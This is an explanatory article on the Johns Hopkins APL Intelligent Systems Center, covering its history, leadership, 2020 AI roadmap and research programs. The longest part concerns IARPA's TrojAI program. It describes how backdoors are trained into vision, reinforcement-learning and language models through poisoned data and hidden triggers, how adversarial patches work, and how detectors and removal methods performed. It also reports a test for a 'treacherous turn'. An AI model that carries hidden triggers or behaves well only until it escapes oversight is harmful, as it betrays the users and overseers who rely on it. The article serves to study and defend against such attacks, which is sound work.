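# The Intelligent Systems Center at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory: founding, leadership and research

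## What the center is, how it began and who has led it

The Intelligent Systems Center is the hub for research on artificial intelligence, robotics and neuroscience at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Laurel, Maryland. APL is a university-affiliated research center, a nonprofit university laboratory that maintains long-term research capabilities for the US Department of Defense. *Evolution of the APL Campus in Howard County* (Dettmer, 2018) traces APL to 1942, when it began war work in a former car dealership in Silver Spring. By 2020 it employed nearly 8,000 people, according to its *2020 Annual Report* (Johns Hopkins APL, 2020). David Van Wie became APL's ninth director in July 2025, as he notes in its *Annual Report 2025* (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). Ralph Semmel had held the post for the previous 15 years.

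APL calls the government bodies that fund its work "sponsors." According to Johns Hopkins APL's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), it had about 100 sponsors that year, including the Navy, the Air Force, NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. A sponsor typically contracts with APL for a particular task. APL also has a budget for research of its own choosing, and the laboratory's management, rather than a sponsor, decided to create the center and funded it.

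### Founding

James Schatz, who headed the department that set up the center, describes its origins in *APL's Research Organization* (Schatz and Charles, 2018). APL created his Research and Exploratory Development Department in 2011 by combining its research scientists with its design engineers and fabrication shops. At first the department mostly supported the rest of the laboratory. By 2014 management wanted it to look further ahead, and the department's leaders picked research areas by guessing which technical disciplines APL would depend on 25 years later.

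APL created the center to get its experts in robotics, autonomous systems, information science and neuroscience working together. The department's usual allocation could not cover it, so APL's Executive Council approved the plan and added new funds. Schatz and Charles describe the center as an experiment. It was APL's first "center of excellence", and people from different departments were meant to work there on a project for a while, sharing facilities and software, and then return to their departments. One early project gathered the laboratory's scattered algorithms for autonomous systems into a single tool kit for everyone at APL. In the summer of 2017 the center ran a challenge with a video-game theme to attract new developers.

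As part of the experiment, APL converted a building on its Montpelier campus, just east of the main site, and left large open areas where robots could move around. Dettmer notes that APL staff had traditionally worked in two-person offices. The designers of a later research building adopted and extended the center's open plan.

Sources differ on the year the center was founded. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Artificial Intelligence Technology Roadmap* (2020) gives 2015. Bart Paulhamus, who later became the center's chief, "co-led the establishment" of it in 2016, according to his biography on *Our Future with Intelligent Systems*, TEDxMidAtlantic's page for a talk he gave in October 2017. Dettmer, who writes about buildings, says the center opened in 2016. APL most likely created the center as an organization in 2015 and moved it into the converted building the next year. This is an inference,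 since no source describes that sequence, but it fits all three accounts.

### Two chiefs

Ashley Llorens was the center's founding chief. He trained as an electrical engineer, specializing in signal processing, and has a master's degree from the University of Illinois. He sat on the task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its biography of him, *Ashley J. Llorens*, says he also votes in the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys.

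That was one of three national panels he had joined by March 2019, when APL announced the appointments in *APL's Chief of Intelligent Systems Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence*. Another was a Defense Science Board task force on counter-autonomy, meaning how to defeat an adversary's autonomous systems and protect one's own. The third was a Naval Studies Board committee for a classified study of how naval forces can keep operating while an enemy degrades their data. Llorens said the appointments gave APL a chance to guide its sponsors' thinking and investments in AI. Much of APL's income comes from those investments, so the appointments mattered to the laboratory too.

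A podcast team from Pew Charitable Trusts visited the center in April 2019, when Llorens led it. A humanoid robot called ISaaC met people at the entrance. Its programmers had taught it to recognize and label certain objects, so it could classify a teddy bear as something that makes people happy. The visitors also saw a drone that could find a perch in an unfamiliar place, and watched roboticist David Handelman steer a pair of robot arms with virtual reality controls.

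Llorens was still chief in late August 2020, according to *Intelligent Systems at Johns Hopkins APL* (Llorens, 2020), his slides of that date for a forum at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. He moved to Microsoft in 2021 as a Distinguished Scientist and now leads its Research Accelerator organization, according to Microsoft's *Ashley Llorens*.

Paulhamus, who succeeded him, came to APL in 2000 with two degrees in computer science and engineering from Penn State. He spent his early career applying machine learning to problems for the defense, intelligence and homeland security agencies. By the time of his 2017 talk, he ran the department's Intelligent Systems and Physical Sciences Branch. He gave the talk with his colleague Glenn Olesen, and it was optimistic about using robotics and augmented reality to restore lost bodily functions. As chief, he wants the center to treat AI, neuroscience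 and robotics as parts of one problem and to do "pioneering research with mission intent", in the words of his biography at the Howard Chamber, the local business association.

It is unclear when he took over or whether anyone ran the center between the two men. The Chamber's biography has no date, though its mention of more than 20 years' experience suggests 2020 or later.

### What the center does now

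Johns Hopkins APL describes the center on its current web page, *Intelligent Systems Center*, as a focal point for research. The center builds partnerships inside and outside the laboratory, hosts projects and technologies that all of APL can use, and acts as the "steward" of APL's AI strategy. This role is looser than direct control, since much of the work under that strategy happens in other departments, which have their own managers and sponsors.

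The center has five laboratories. The Robotics Lab has a 300-square-foot motion-capture area, where cameras track how machines move, and a mobile laboratory for field trials. The Innovation Lab is the base for much of APL's work on ground robots and robotic manipulation. Researchers use the Neuroengineering Lab to test connections between machines and the nervous system. The GenAISys Lab covers about 1,000 square feet and gives staff access to a computing cluster for generative AI. In the Complex Systems Lab, staff apply AI and mathematics to biological, physical and Earth systems.

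APL lists seven focus areas for the center. Robotics Intelligence covers robots that can work alongside people in difficult surroundings, and Robust and Resilient AI covers systems that hold up under uncertainty and attack. Lifelong Learning Machines covers systems that keep adapting after they enter service. Neural Interfaces connects devices directly to the nervous system, while Neuroscience-Inspired AI borrows from biology for algorithms and hardware. Mission-Focused Generative AI includes large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write and follow instructions. AI for Complex Systems deals with problems that involve both Earth systems and national security. In one example, described in Johns Hopkins APL's *Artificial Intelligence*, center researchers Elizabeth Reilly and Jason Lee use mathematical models to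 work out how different shocks would affect food security.

The 2024 version of Johns Hopkins APL's *Intelligent Systems Center* listed six areas, which did not include generative AI. One of them, Artificial Intelligence for Climate Action, has since become AI for Complex Systems. The two descriptions of that area match almost word for word, except that the older one has the intersection of "climate change and national security" and the newer one replaces climate change with "Earth systems". Neither version gives a reason for the change, so it is unclear from the descriptions alone whether the research changed or only its label.

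The focus of the center's laboratories shifted in the same direction. In 2024 there were four laboratories, including an AI Arena for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The current list of laboratories no longer includes the AI Arena but has new ones for generative AI and complex systems.

### The 2020 roadmap

The roadmap of January 2020 is the public version of the strategy that the center oversees. Llorens led the team of about 50 people from across APL who wrote it. They imagined possible futures, such as a robotic mission that plans its own exploration of another planet, and then looked for the abilities that all of these futures would require.

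Johns Hopkins APL defines an intelligent system as an agent that can perceive its surroundings, decide what to do, keep its actions within set limits, and work with people and other agents toward goals that humans have specified. It may be a robot or only software. A neural network that identifies pictures of cats perceives and decides, but it probably doesn't act on its decision, so the team called it AI but not an intelligent system. The definition is still broad enough that the team counted APL's wartime proximity fuze as an intelligent system, because it sensed its surroundings, determined whether the conditions for detonation were right, and acted.

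Trust is another requirement. The team meant that people should have "appropriately calibrated" confidence in a system's ability to do what its designers intended, and to do it ethically. Operators who overrate a system or ignore its good advice both fail to meet this standard.

The roadmap has four goals, each with steps at three distances. In condensed form, APL wanted machines that could do the following:

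| Goal | Within 3 years | In 3 to 10 years | Beyond 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous perception | Reason over a model of their surroundings and learn where to direct attention | Reason about people and other machines, and predict their behavior | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise; learn by exploring |
| Superhuman decision-making and autonomous action | Choose suitable behaviors by learning from data | Plan and carry out actions across networks of many agents | Act strategically over long periods and at several levels of abstraction |
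| Human-machine teaming at the speed of thought | Work from human support, common world models and labeled data | Work with people through natural language and demonstration | Infer what people intend through shared cognition |
| Safe and assured operation | Run on components and architectures with assured behavior | Extend that assurance to groups of agents, and resist attack | Keep their goals aligned with people's, weigh risks and reason ethically |

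For perception, the team gave the example of a camera system that notices someone carrying an empty water bottle and predicts that the person will head for the water fountain. The military counterpart is a surveillance system that sees part of an army's movements and infers its tactics. The most ambitious example of decision-making was a machine that might help the Pentagon choose what kind of fighting force to build, or help the National Science Foundation decide on long-term investments against global warming. For teaming, the distant hope was a machine that could use brain signals to "essentially read our minds".

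This plan has no separate heading for generative AI. The closest item is the middle step under teaming, machines that work with people through natural language, which APL expected in three to ten years. The timing was a fair guess, but the team expected industry and universities to make the general advances in language and saw APL's task as adapting them to particular missions.

APL's discussion of a drone best explains its approach to autonomy. Designers can let the AI choose from a short menu of scripted maneuvers, which makes it easier to train and gives people more reason to trust it, but limits how much the drone can improve. Or they can let the AI work the low-level controls directly. It may then discover something new and fly better, but it is harder to train and to trust. APL did not say where between these two options a military system should fall.

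The roadmap was about as open-ended on weapons. The team acknowledged "considerable controversy" over delegating authority for autonomous action to some systems, including weapons. They said the actions open to a system must be based on a framework of values, ethics and mission objectives, and elsewhere they called for clear policy on which decisions a machine may make. They did not propose such a policy or rule out any use, leaving others to set the limits. Their plan for more capable autonomous systems includes defensive weapons, and one of its medium-term examples is a group of ships that would autonomously coordinate its defense against incoming missiles.

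The team was more definite about safety. It described several ways to attack a working AI system, such as altering its input images or corrupting its training data, and expected more to come. It also argued that competent systems would be hard to build even if no one attacked them, because simple goals can be difficult to achieve in a complicated world. It wrote that keeping highly autonomous systems aligned with the goals people give them was a "grand challenge" that would take decades of research.

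The team then said it thought the academic field of AI safety had mostly focused on existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity as a whole. APL offered to bring that field closer to the practical difficulties of fielding real systems. The offer has some merit, since a laboratory that tests military equipment knows a good deal about how systems fail in real use. But it doesn't resolve the worry about existential risk, because a system can pass every available practical test and still pursue the wrong goal once it is capable enough for that to matter.

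The roadmap uses the phrase "human intent" for the intentions a system should follow. Paulhamus and Llorens co-wrote a conference paper on the roadmap the following year, *The JHU/APL AI technology roadmap* (Wolmetz, Katyal and colleagues, 2021), in which the aim for national security is a system that will "stay true to commander's intent". This is a natural reading of alignment for a defense laboratory, but it is narrower than a promise to act in the interest of people in general.

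### Telling the center's work from APL's

The roadmap argued that a physicist or engineer could learn the tools of machine learning fairly easily, while deep knowledge of undersea warfare or spaceflight took years. It therefore proposed teaching AI to specialists throughout APL. As a result, AI projects are spread across the laboratory. APL's general AI page lists the center's focus areas alongside a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, AI for wargames, and Golden Horde, a project on networked weapons that would work together against air defenses. The center also shares some of its focus areas. Five of them, one under its older name, appear as featured work in Johns Hopkins APL's *Human and Machine Intelligence*, the page of a research program that Michael Wolmetz manages.

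The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, probably the most widely watched AI event held in the center's building, show how easily credit can be misplaced. DARPA wanted to know whether AI could learn to dogfight, and chose eight teams to try it in simulation. APL's role is clear. DARPA (2019) announced beforehand that the laboratory was developing and managing the simulated air environment. APL also ran the contests and supplied opponents for the teams to train against. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents ranging from "Zombie", which flew straight and level at a fixed speed, to an agent that had learned entirely by fighting copies of itself.

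APL trained that last kind of agent in software called the Coliseum. The Coliseum kept a pool of frozen copies of an agent's earlier versions, and the newest version fought them repeatedly, meeting the stronger ones more often. Each time the newest version was winning a large enough share of its fights, the software added a frozen copy of it to the pool and moved the task a step closer to the full dogfight. The simulation ran much faster than real time, so an agent could fight a great many times.

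In the final, on August 20, 2020, an agent from the Maryland company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. DeMay and colleagues conclude that AI agents could surpass human experts. They base this on five simulated fights with a single pilot, and they concede that the agents had unrealistic advantages, such as perfect information about the state of the fight. The result is much weaker evidence about real air combat than about aim and reaction in a simulator.

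The center's documented role was to provide the room for the finals. APL broadcast them from the center's Gym, which held the commentators' stage, the virtual reality cockpit and the area where the dogfights ran. The Coliseum, however, came out of a project that APL's Force Projection Sector had started in 2018. The APL account has four authors, three from that sector and one from the National Security Analysis Department. Johns Hopkins APL's *AlphaDogfight Trials* credits the laboratory as a whole with the simulation and the opponents. Some of the center's people may well have helped. DeMay and colleagues thank David Handelman, the roboticist whom Pew's visitors had met at the center the year before, but do not specify what he did.

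Research can be credited to the center when APL or another source identifies a researcher as working there, describes a tool as the center's own, or lists the work under one of the center's focus areas. Without a link of that kind, the credit belongs to APL, even if the center hosted an event based on the research.

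## Testing AI systems for hidden backdoors and other weaknesses

The roadmap's goal of safe and assured operation requires a way to check a system before anyone relies on it. This is especially hard if someone has tampered with the system. A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that an attacker hides in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small pattern in an image or a phrase in a text. APL's main public work on the problem was for TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency.

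IARPA gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian, while still labeling everyone else correctly. Its owner could test it on thousands of ordinary photographs and notice nothing wrong, because attackers choose triggers that rarely appear in typical inputs.

In Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, APL research engineer Kiran Karra describes two ways a trojan can get into a model. The best models are so expensive to train that organizations often buy them ready-made, and someone may have added a trojan before the sale. Organizations that train their own models usually get some of the data from elsewhere. An attacker who has planted examples in that data can teach the model to link the trigger with a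 wrong answer. Cleaning the data would help, but IARPA considers the huge public data sets now in use impractical to monitor. IARPA also warns that a trojan could survive when a developer adapts a published model to a new purpose.

### APL's early experiments

Most academic research on backdoors used digital triggers, which exist only in the image file. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes how APL researchers tested whether a printed pattern in a real scene would also work. They trained a backdoor into a common object detection model, which finds and labels the things in a picture, and used a bull's-eye as the trigger. When a person wore the bull's-eye, the model labeled the person a teddy bear. It labeled people correctly without the bull's-eye, and putting the pattern on a chair had no effect. The experiment shows that a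 physical trigger can work, but the paper gives no success rate.

The team also studied adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker designs after a model has been trained, to confuse it without tampering with it. The researchers designed patches for different ranges of size and rotation, then measured how often each one fooled the model at various sizes and angles. Size had the largest effect. Patches designed to work over a wide range of angles had what the team called a "jack-of-all-trades, master of none" problem.

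The result on size is mildly reassuring for defenders, because a large patch is easier to notice. But Drenkow and colleagues then designed partly transparent patches, which can be larger without being as conspicuous, and measured the trade-off between visibility and success. Later papers on APL's research page for the center examine the effect of a patch's orientation in three dimensions and ways to detect manipulated images without knowing the type of attack in advance.

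One researcher trained the teddy bear backdoor in a matter of hours. Michael Wolmetz of APL called it "completely undetectable, for now" in the laboratory's description of its work for TrojAI.

### How TrojAI worked

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and formally started it in 2020, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). IARPA first planned a two-year program, according to its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), but extended it in 2022 and added removing trojans to its aims. The last test rounds date from late 2024.

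The program was for organizations that receive a finished model and can't see how its maker trained it. Four main contractors worked on detectors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton Labs and SRI International. A separate test and evaluation team created the trojaned models and scored the detectors. Its members came from APL, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

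For each round, the test team trained a collection of models, about half of them with trojans. It published some and kept the rest secret. Contractors and outside researchers could submit detection software, which NIST ran on isolated machines before posting the scores on a public leaderboard. This prevented competitors from inspecting the secret models by hand.

The team produced 19,264 models in all, from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The first rounds used image classifiers trained on pictures of traffic signs against street scenes. Later rounds covered object detection, text analysis, malware detection, reinforcement learning agents, and large language models.

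A badly trained model can make the same mistake consistently, which looks much like a trojan. The test team therefore had to make its models accurate and as resistant as reasonably possible to adversarial patches and similar tricks. Even so, Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major issue throughout the program.

NIST ran the servers and the leaderboard. APL's share of the work is harder to identify because the final report lists 12 APL staff among its authors but mostly credits the test team as a whole. The best evidence concerns the reinforcement learning rounds, for which the report cites earlier research by Karra and Chace Ashcraft, both of APL. APL probably did much of the work on those rounds, though this is an inference.

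In one of these rounds, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding squares of lava. A trojaned agent does this properly until it sees lava squares in the shape of a cross, then moves into the lava. Such a cross can occur by chance in this environment, which makes the threat more realistic because an attacker would only have to arrange the agent's surroundings, not tamper with its sensors. In another round, a simulated vehicle drives toward a target among wandering objects. If those objects start to flank or tail it, the trojaned vehicle goes after the obstacle it should avoid.

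The test team also looked for a "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system behaving well only until people can no longer stop it. The researchers set up rewards that favored such a turn, but no agent learned one on its own. They could easily train similar behavior into agents, though. The negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems because the team tested agents only in simple environments.

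### How the detectors work

The contractors developed two main families of detector. One, weight analysis, examines a model's weights, the numbers set during training, without running the model. The software calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average, the extremes and measures of how the weights vary together. A second program then learns from labeled examples which statistics tend to go with trojans. The method is fast once the second program is trained, but the training requires similar models with and without trojans. The method gives only a probability that a model contains a trojan and does not indicate what the trigger might be.

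Trigger inversion software searches for a backdoor's trigger by adding a candidate pattern to normal inputs and repeatedly adjusting it to push the model toward a particular wrong answer. If a small pattern consistently produces that answer, the model is suspect, and investigators have a possible trigger to examine. The search can be very slow. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per object detection model, while one round had a limit of 10 minutes. A Purdue University group cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising candidates.

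TrojAI's main measure of success was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the image classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues list were between 0.91 and 0.93. For five later rounds, they give results for both families:

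| Models tested | Weight analysis (ICSI) | Trigger inversion and related methods (best listed) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Lava grid with a fixed layout, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Lava grid with a random layout, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

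The "related methods" include SRI's detector for the lava grids. It measures how an agent's choices respond to small changes in its observations, without reconstructing a trigger. A trojaned agent may not treat lava as something to avoid.

These results made Wolmetz's remark about undetectable backdoors out of date, at least for the kinds of trojan tested. Purdue's method worked well on object detectors, the type of model APL had used for its teddy bear demonstration.

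The detectors did not generalize well, however. One form of weight analysis scored 1.00 on the fixed lava grid but about 0.5, no better than chance, on the object detectors. When the test team ran image detectors from one round on models from other rounds, many did poorly, although one group's submissions became more general with each round. Larger models were harder to check with weight analysis because many tiny changes can add up to a trojan.

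Some models also develop "natural trojans" without any attacker. A model might learn to recognize cows partly by the grass behind them, for example, and someone could exploit that shortcut later. Natural trojans make it harder to tell sabotage from poor training, though an owner would want to know about either.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that a flagged model has a trojan, because that depends on how common trojans are. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a trojan, and that a detector catches 90% of trojans but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have trojans, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models, so only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, have trojans. If half of the models had trojans, as in TrojAI's collections, about 95% of the models flagged by the same detector would have them.

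Nobody knows what share of models contain trojans. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories with TrojAI's methods had not revealed any coordinated attack on widely used systems. If trojans are much rarer than 1 in 100, nearly all alarms from such a detector would be false. The detector could still help people decide which models to examine more closely.

### Language models and the removal of trojans

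Detectors from Purdue and SRI both achieved a perfect score of 1.00 in the language model round of April 2024. But that round had only 12 secret test models, and their trojans were fairly easy to find. Each trojan had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, which the models had nearly memorized. Given the word "mercury", for instance, one model would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". Purdue's method looked for the same memorization in the responses. It tried each possible opening of a hidden response and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty.

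The test team then made the hidden behavior less predictable. In one example, the trigger caused a model to answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product. The model could make up new advertisements to suit the question, so a detector had no single response to recover.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" despite the perfect scores. There are too many possible text inputs to search, and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a set phrase. They conclude that these problems make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This conclusion goes further than the published scores alone justify, but those scores come from a much easier version of the problem.

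Examining the models' internal activity helped only in part. In one experiment, researchers applied sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into more understandable features, to a small language model, but they couldn't identify a feature that belonged to the trojan. Simpler probes were much better at detecting when a trojan was active, with an average best AUC of 0.935. However, the researchers had to know the trigger to train the probes, so they are more useful for studying a known trojan than for finding an unknown one.

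It is even harder to remove a trojan with confidence. TrojAI scored removal by multiplying the fraction of the trojan's success rate that the repair eliminated by the fraction of the model's normal accuracy that remained. A perfect repair would score 1. On image classifiers, an SRI method that corrects a network's internal activity as it runs scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights.

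The best result for language models on a December 2024 leaderboard was only 0.52, and the trojans still worked about 66% of the time after that repair. Another team reduced this to about 40%, but its repair mostly damaged the models, which then scored only 25% on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, about the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved and recommend that organizations combine several defenses, including checking where models and data come from and monitoring models after deployment.

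### What the center claims

Johns Hopkins APL's research page for the center lists methods to create and test backdoors at scale as recent work, and cites software by Karra, Ashcraft and Neil Fendley. It also lists the patch studies and a method to "sanitize" networks that may contain backdoors. The page shows Fendley demonstrating the teddy bear backdoor and identifies him as a TrojAI researcher. These details connect the center to the tools and some of the people, but they don't establish that TrojAI is a project of the center. The contractors developed the successful detectors.

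The center also calls test and evaluation one of its core missions. For generative AI, this includes red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a system fail so that its owner can fix it. According to APL's *Mission-Focused Generative AI*, center researchers serve on red teams that look for vulnerabilities in sponsors' systems and develop countermeasures. They are concerned with models that state falsehoods as facts or reveal sensitive information from their training data. The description doesn't include results or name the systems tested, so outsiders can't judge how well the red-teaming works. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers.

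### Wider efforts on AI safety

In March 2024 APL joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST had formed to bring companies, universities and other organizations into its work on AI testing and standards. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is unclear what APL has contributed to the consortium.

Johns Hopkins has a separate Institute for Assured Autonomy in Baltimore, to which the university committed $30 million in 2020. APL and the university's engineering school run it jointly, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*. Jim Bellingham, an expert on underwater robots, became its executive director in 2021. Its two co-directors, Tony Dahbura of the engineering school and Cara LaPointe of APL, stayed on.

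Both the institute and the center study attacks against AI. The center does research for APL and its government sponsors, while the institute also studies how autonomous machines fit into society, including policy and governance. In 2020 the institute funded ten two-year projects across the university, on subjects such as a policy framework for autonomous vehicles, software for managing air traffic safely, and privacy and fairness in AI.

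## Machines that keep learning, and research that draws on the brain

Engineers usually train an AI system, test it and stop its learning before deployment. The system may later encounter weather, equipment or tasks that its training didn't cover. In 2018 DARPA began a program called Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) to develop systems that could keep learning after deployment. APL researchers helped create the program's measures and test environments, so their role was closer to an evaluator's, as in TrojAI. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Lifelong Learning Machines*, the center's engineers and scientists do the laboratory's work on lifelong learning.

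### Catastrophic forgetting

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on something new. A neural network keeps all its skills in one set of weights. Training on a second task adjusts those weights to suit it, and ordinary training does nothing to protect the settings the first task needs. A network that can recognize ships in clear weather may therefore get worse at it while learning to recognize them in fog. Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a finished model on new material.

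Freezing the weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma. L2M teams' compromises included making the weights that matter most to old tasks harder to change and using replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training.

### Five measures of lifelong learning

*Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) explains how the program scored its systems. An agent goes through a "lifetime" that alternates blocks of training with tests on all its tasks, and it can't learn during the tests. For comparison, the researchers train single-task experts, agents of the same kind that practice only one task.

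Suppose that an agent learns tennis and then badminton, with invented test scores out of 100. Before training it scores 20 in both. After tennis training it scores 80 in tennis and 30 in badminton. After badminton training it scores 90 in badminton but only 60 in tennis. Over 600 practice games of badminton it averages 72 points, and it reaches its peak of 90 after 400 games. A badminton expert averages 60 over its own 600 games and peaks at 100 at the end of them. The five measures then work out as follows:

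| Measure | Formula | Passing value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later test score on a task − test score just after the latest training on it | 0 or more | 60 − 80 = −20 |
| Forward transfer | Score on an unlearned task after learning another ÷ score before | 1 or more | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 |
| Backward transfer | Score on an old task after learning a new one ÷ score before | 1 or more | 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 |
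| Performance relative to a single-task expert | Total score during practice ÷ expert's total over the same amount of practice | 1 or more | 72 ÷ 60 = 1.2 |
| Sample efficiency | (Peak score ÷ expert's peak) × (expert's practice needed to peak ÷ agent's) | 1 or more | (90 ÷ 100) × (600 ÷ 400) = 1.35 |

This agent passes three of the five tests despite losing a quarter of its tennis score, which is why the program didn't rely on a single number. When there were more tasks, the researchers averaged each measure over the tasks or pairs of tasks.

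The transfer ratios can be misleading when the starting score is low. If the agent had begun with 2 points in badminton instead of 20, the same ten-point gain would have given a forward transfer of 6. With a starting score of zero, the ratio is undefined. New and colleagues therefore preferred a "contrast", (after − before) ÷ (after + before), for which zero means no change. The program's later results use ratios because they are easier to interpret.

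To test transfer, researchers also need tasks that resemble one another in known ways. MetaArcade lets them build simple two-dimensional arcade games and change their appearance, available actions or rewards separately. L2Explorer, which APL describes as the center's own, is a three-dimensional world that an agent explores from a first-person view. Researchers can reconfigure it during a run and arrange the resulting tasks into a long curriculum.

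### What the program's systems achieved

Five teams from outside APL built systems for different simulated worlds. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, report average results for several versions of each. The table shows one version per team:

| Team leader and task | Maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative to expert | Sample efficiency |
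|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania: finding household objects | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne: recognizing vehicles and traffic signs from a drone | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| HRL Laboratories: driving a car and a motorcycle | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Argonne National Laboratory: exploring in L2Explorer | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI International: small battles and mining in StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

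The systems were much better at carrying skills over to new tasks than at retaining them. Of the 18 versions, 13 met the standard for forward transfer and only 3 met the standard for performance maintenance. Across all five measures, the systems passed slightly more than half the time. The paper gives the total as 52 of 90 in one place and 45 of 85 in another. The maintenance standard was strict, since any forgetting counted as a failure. Some of the forward transfer was easy to achieve, because most of SRI's tasks were similar battles and its team expected even an agent trained on a single task to do well on the others.

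Individual systems showed trade-offs. Pennsylvania's team compared two ways of learning to classify objects. One had a sample efficiency of 3.40 but a maintenance score of −20.81, while the other scored 1.61 and −0.44. The team chose to develop the second, which was slower but steadier. At Teledyne, a component for consolidating memories raised forward transfer from 10.47 to 11.69 but cut maintenance from 1.68 to 0.56.

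HRL got a less expected result with its driving system, which protected old skills by making weights "stiff". When the team reduced the stiffness to a tenth of its usual value, average maintenance improved from −2.73 to 0.26 and performance relative to an expert rose from 1.57 to 2.07, but sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. The agent switched tasks often in this test, and the team had predicted that strong protection would preserve half-learned skills. The changes in relative performance and sample efficiency were statistically significant, but the improvement in maintenance just missed the usual threshold.

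These trade-offs may not hold in general. Across all the results, maintenance had almost no correlation with forward transfer (0.06) and a weak negative correlation with sample efficiency (−0.25). A designer may well have to choose between stability and flexibility in a particular system, but these data don't show that systems that forget less are worse at transfer.

The program also tried to measure how quickly a system recovers a skill after losing it. Baker and colleagues abandoned this measure as unsuccessful, partly because some systems never recovered. They also left out the computing resources a system needs, which would matter a great deal on a drone or a small robot.

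These results come from an earlier period of AI and are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Lifelong learning is still one of the center's focus areas, but the newest publication on APL's page about it dates from 2023. Researchers elsewhere are still working on the related problem of robots that fail in unfamiliar conditions. *FLYNN* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a navigation network designed to tolerate new surroundings and the loss of sensory input. Its structure comes directly from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, an approach that APL had also been exploring.

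### Looking for useful patterns in connectomes

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers photograph thin layers of brain tissue with an electron microscope, and software traces the neurons and the synapses where they connect. Experts then correct the software's mistakes. A single data set can include hundreds of thousands of neurons.

One of the best-known collections, which covers part of a mouse's cortex, came from MICrONS, an IARPA program that studied brain circuits to improve machine learning. Johns Hopkins APL led the program's testing and evaluation. The center also helps host connectomes for other scientists and writes software for analyzing them, according to APL's *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*.

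Some of this software looks for motifs, small wiring patterns that recur throughout a brain. *Exploiting Large Neuroimaging Datasets to Create Connectome-Constrained Approaches* (Johnson, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. A motif might be three neurons in which A connects to B and C, and B also connects to C. The software finds every instance of that pattern in the connectome. Any large network contains many such triangles by chance, so the team compares the count with counts from randomly rewired versions of the same network. The search starts with very simple patterns and adds detail only to promising ones, which reduces billions of candidates to a few dozen that are more common than expected by chance.

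The team took a set of these motifs from a map of about half a fruit fly's brain and used them as building blocks for artificial networks. A program assembles many candidate networks, tests them on a task and makes new variations of the best ones. Johnson and colleagues were still investigating whether the fly motifs sped up the search or improved the finished networks, so this work has not demonstrated a benefit for AI.

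### A fly's compass on a robot

APL researchers took their work on one circuit much further. *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation in an insect ring attractor network* (Robinson, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues, 2022) models the part of a fruit fly's brain that tracks which way the fly is facing. Its "compass" neurons form a ring, and a bump of activity on the ring marks the current direction. When the fly turns, signals about its turning speed move the bump around the ring. Small errors add up, so the fly also uses landmarks to correct its sense of direction.

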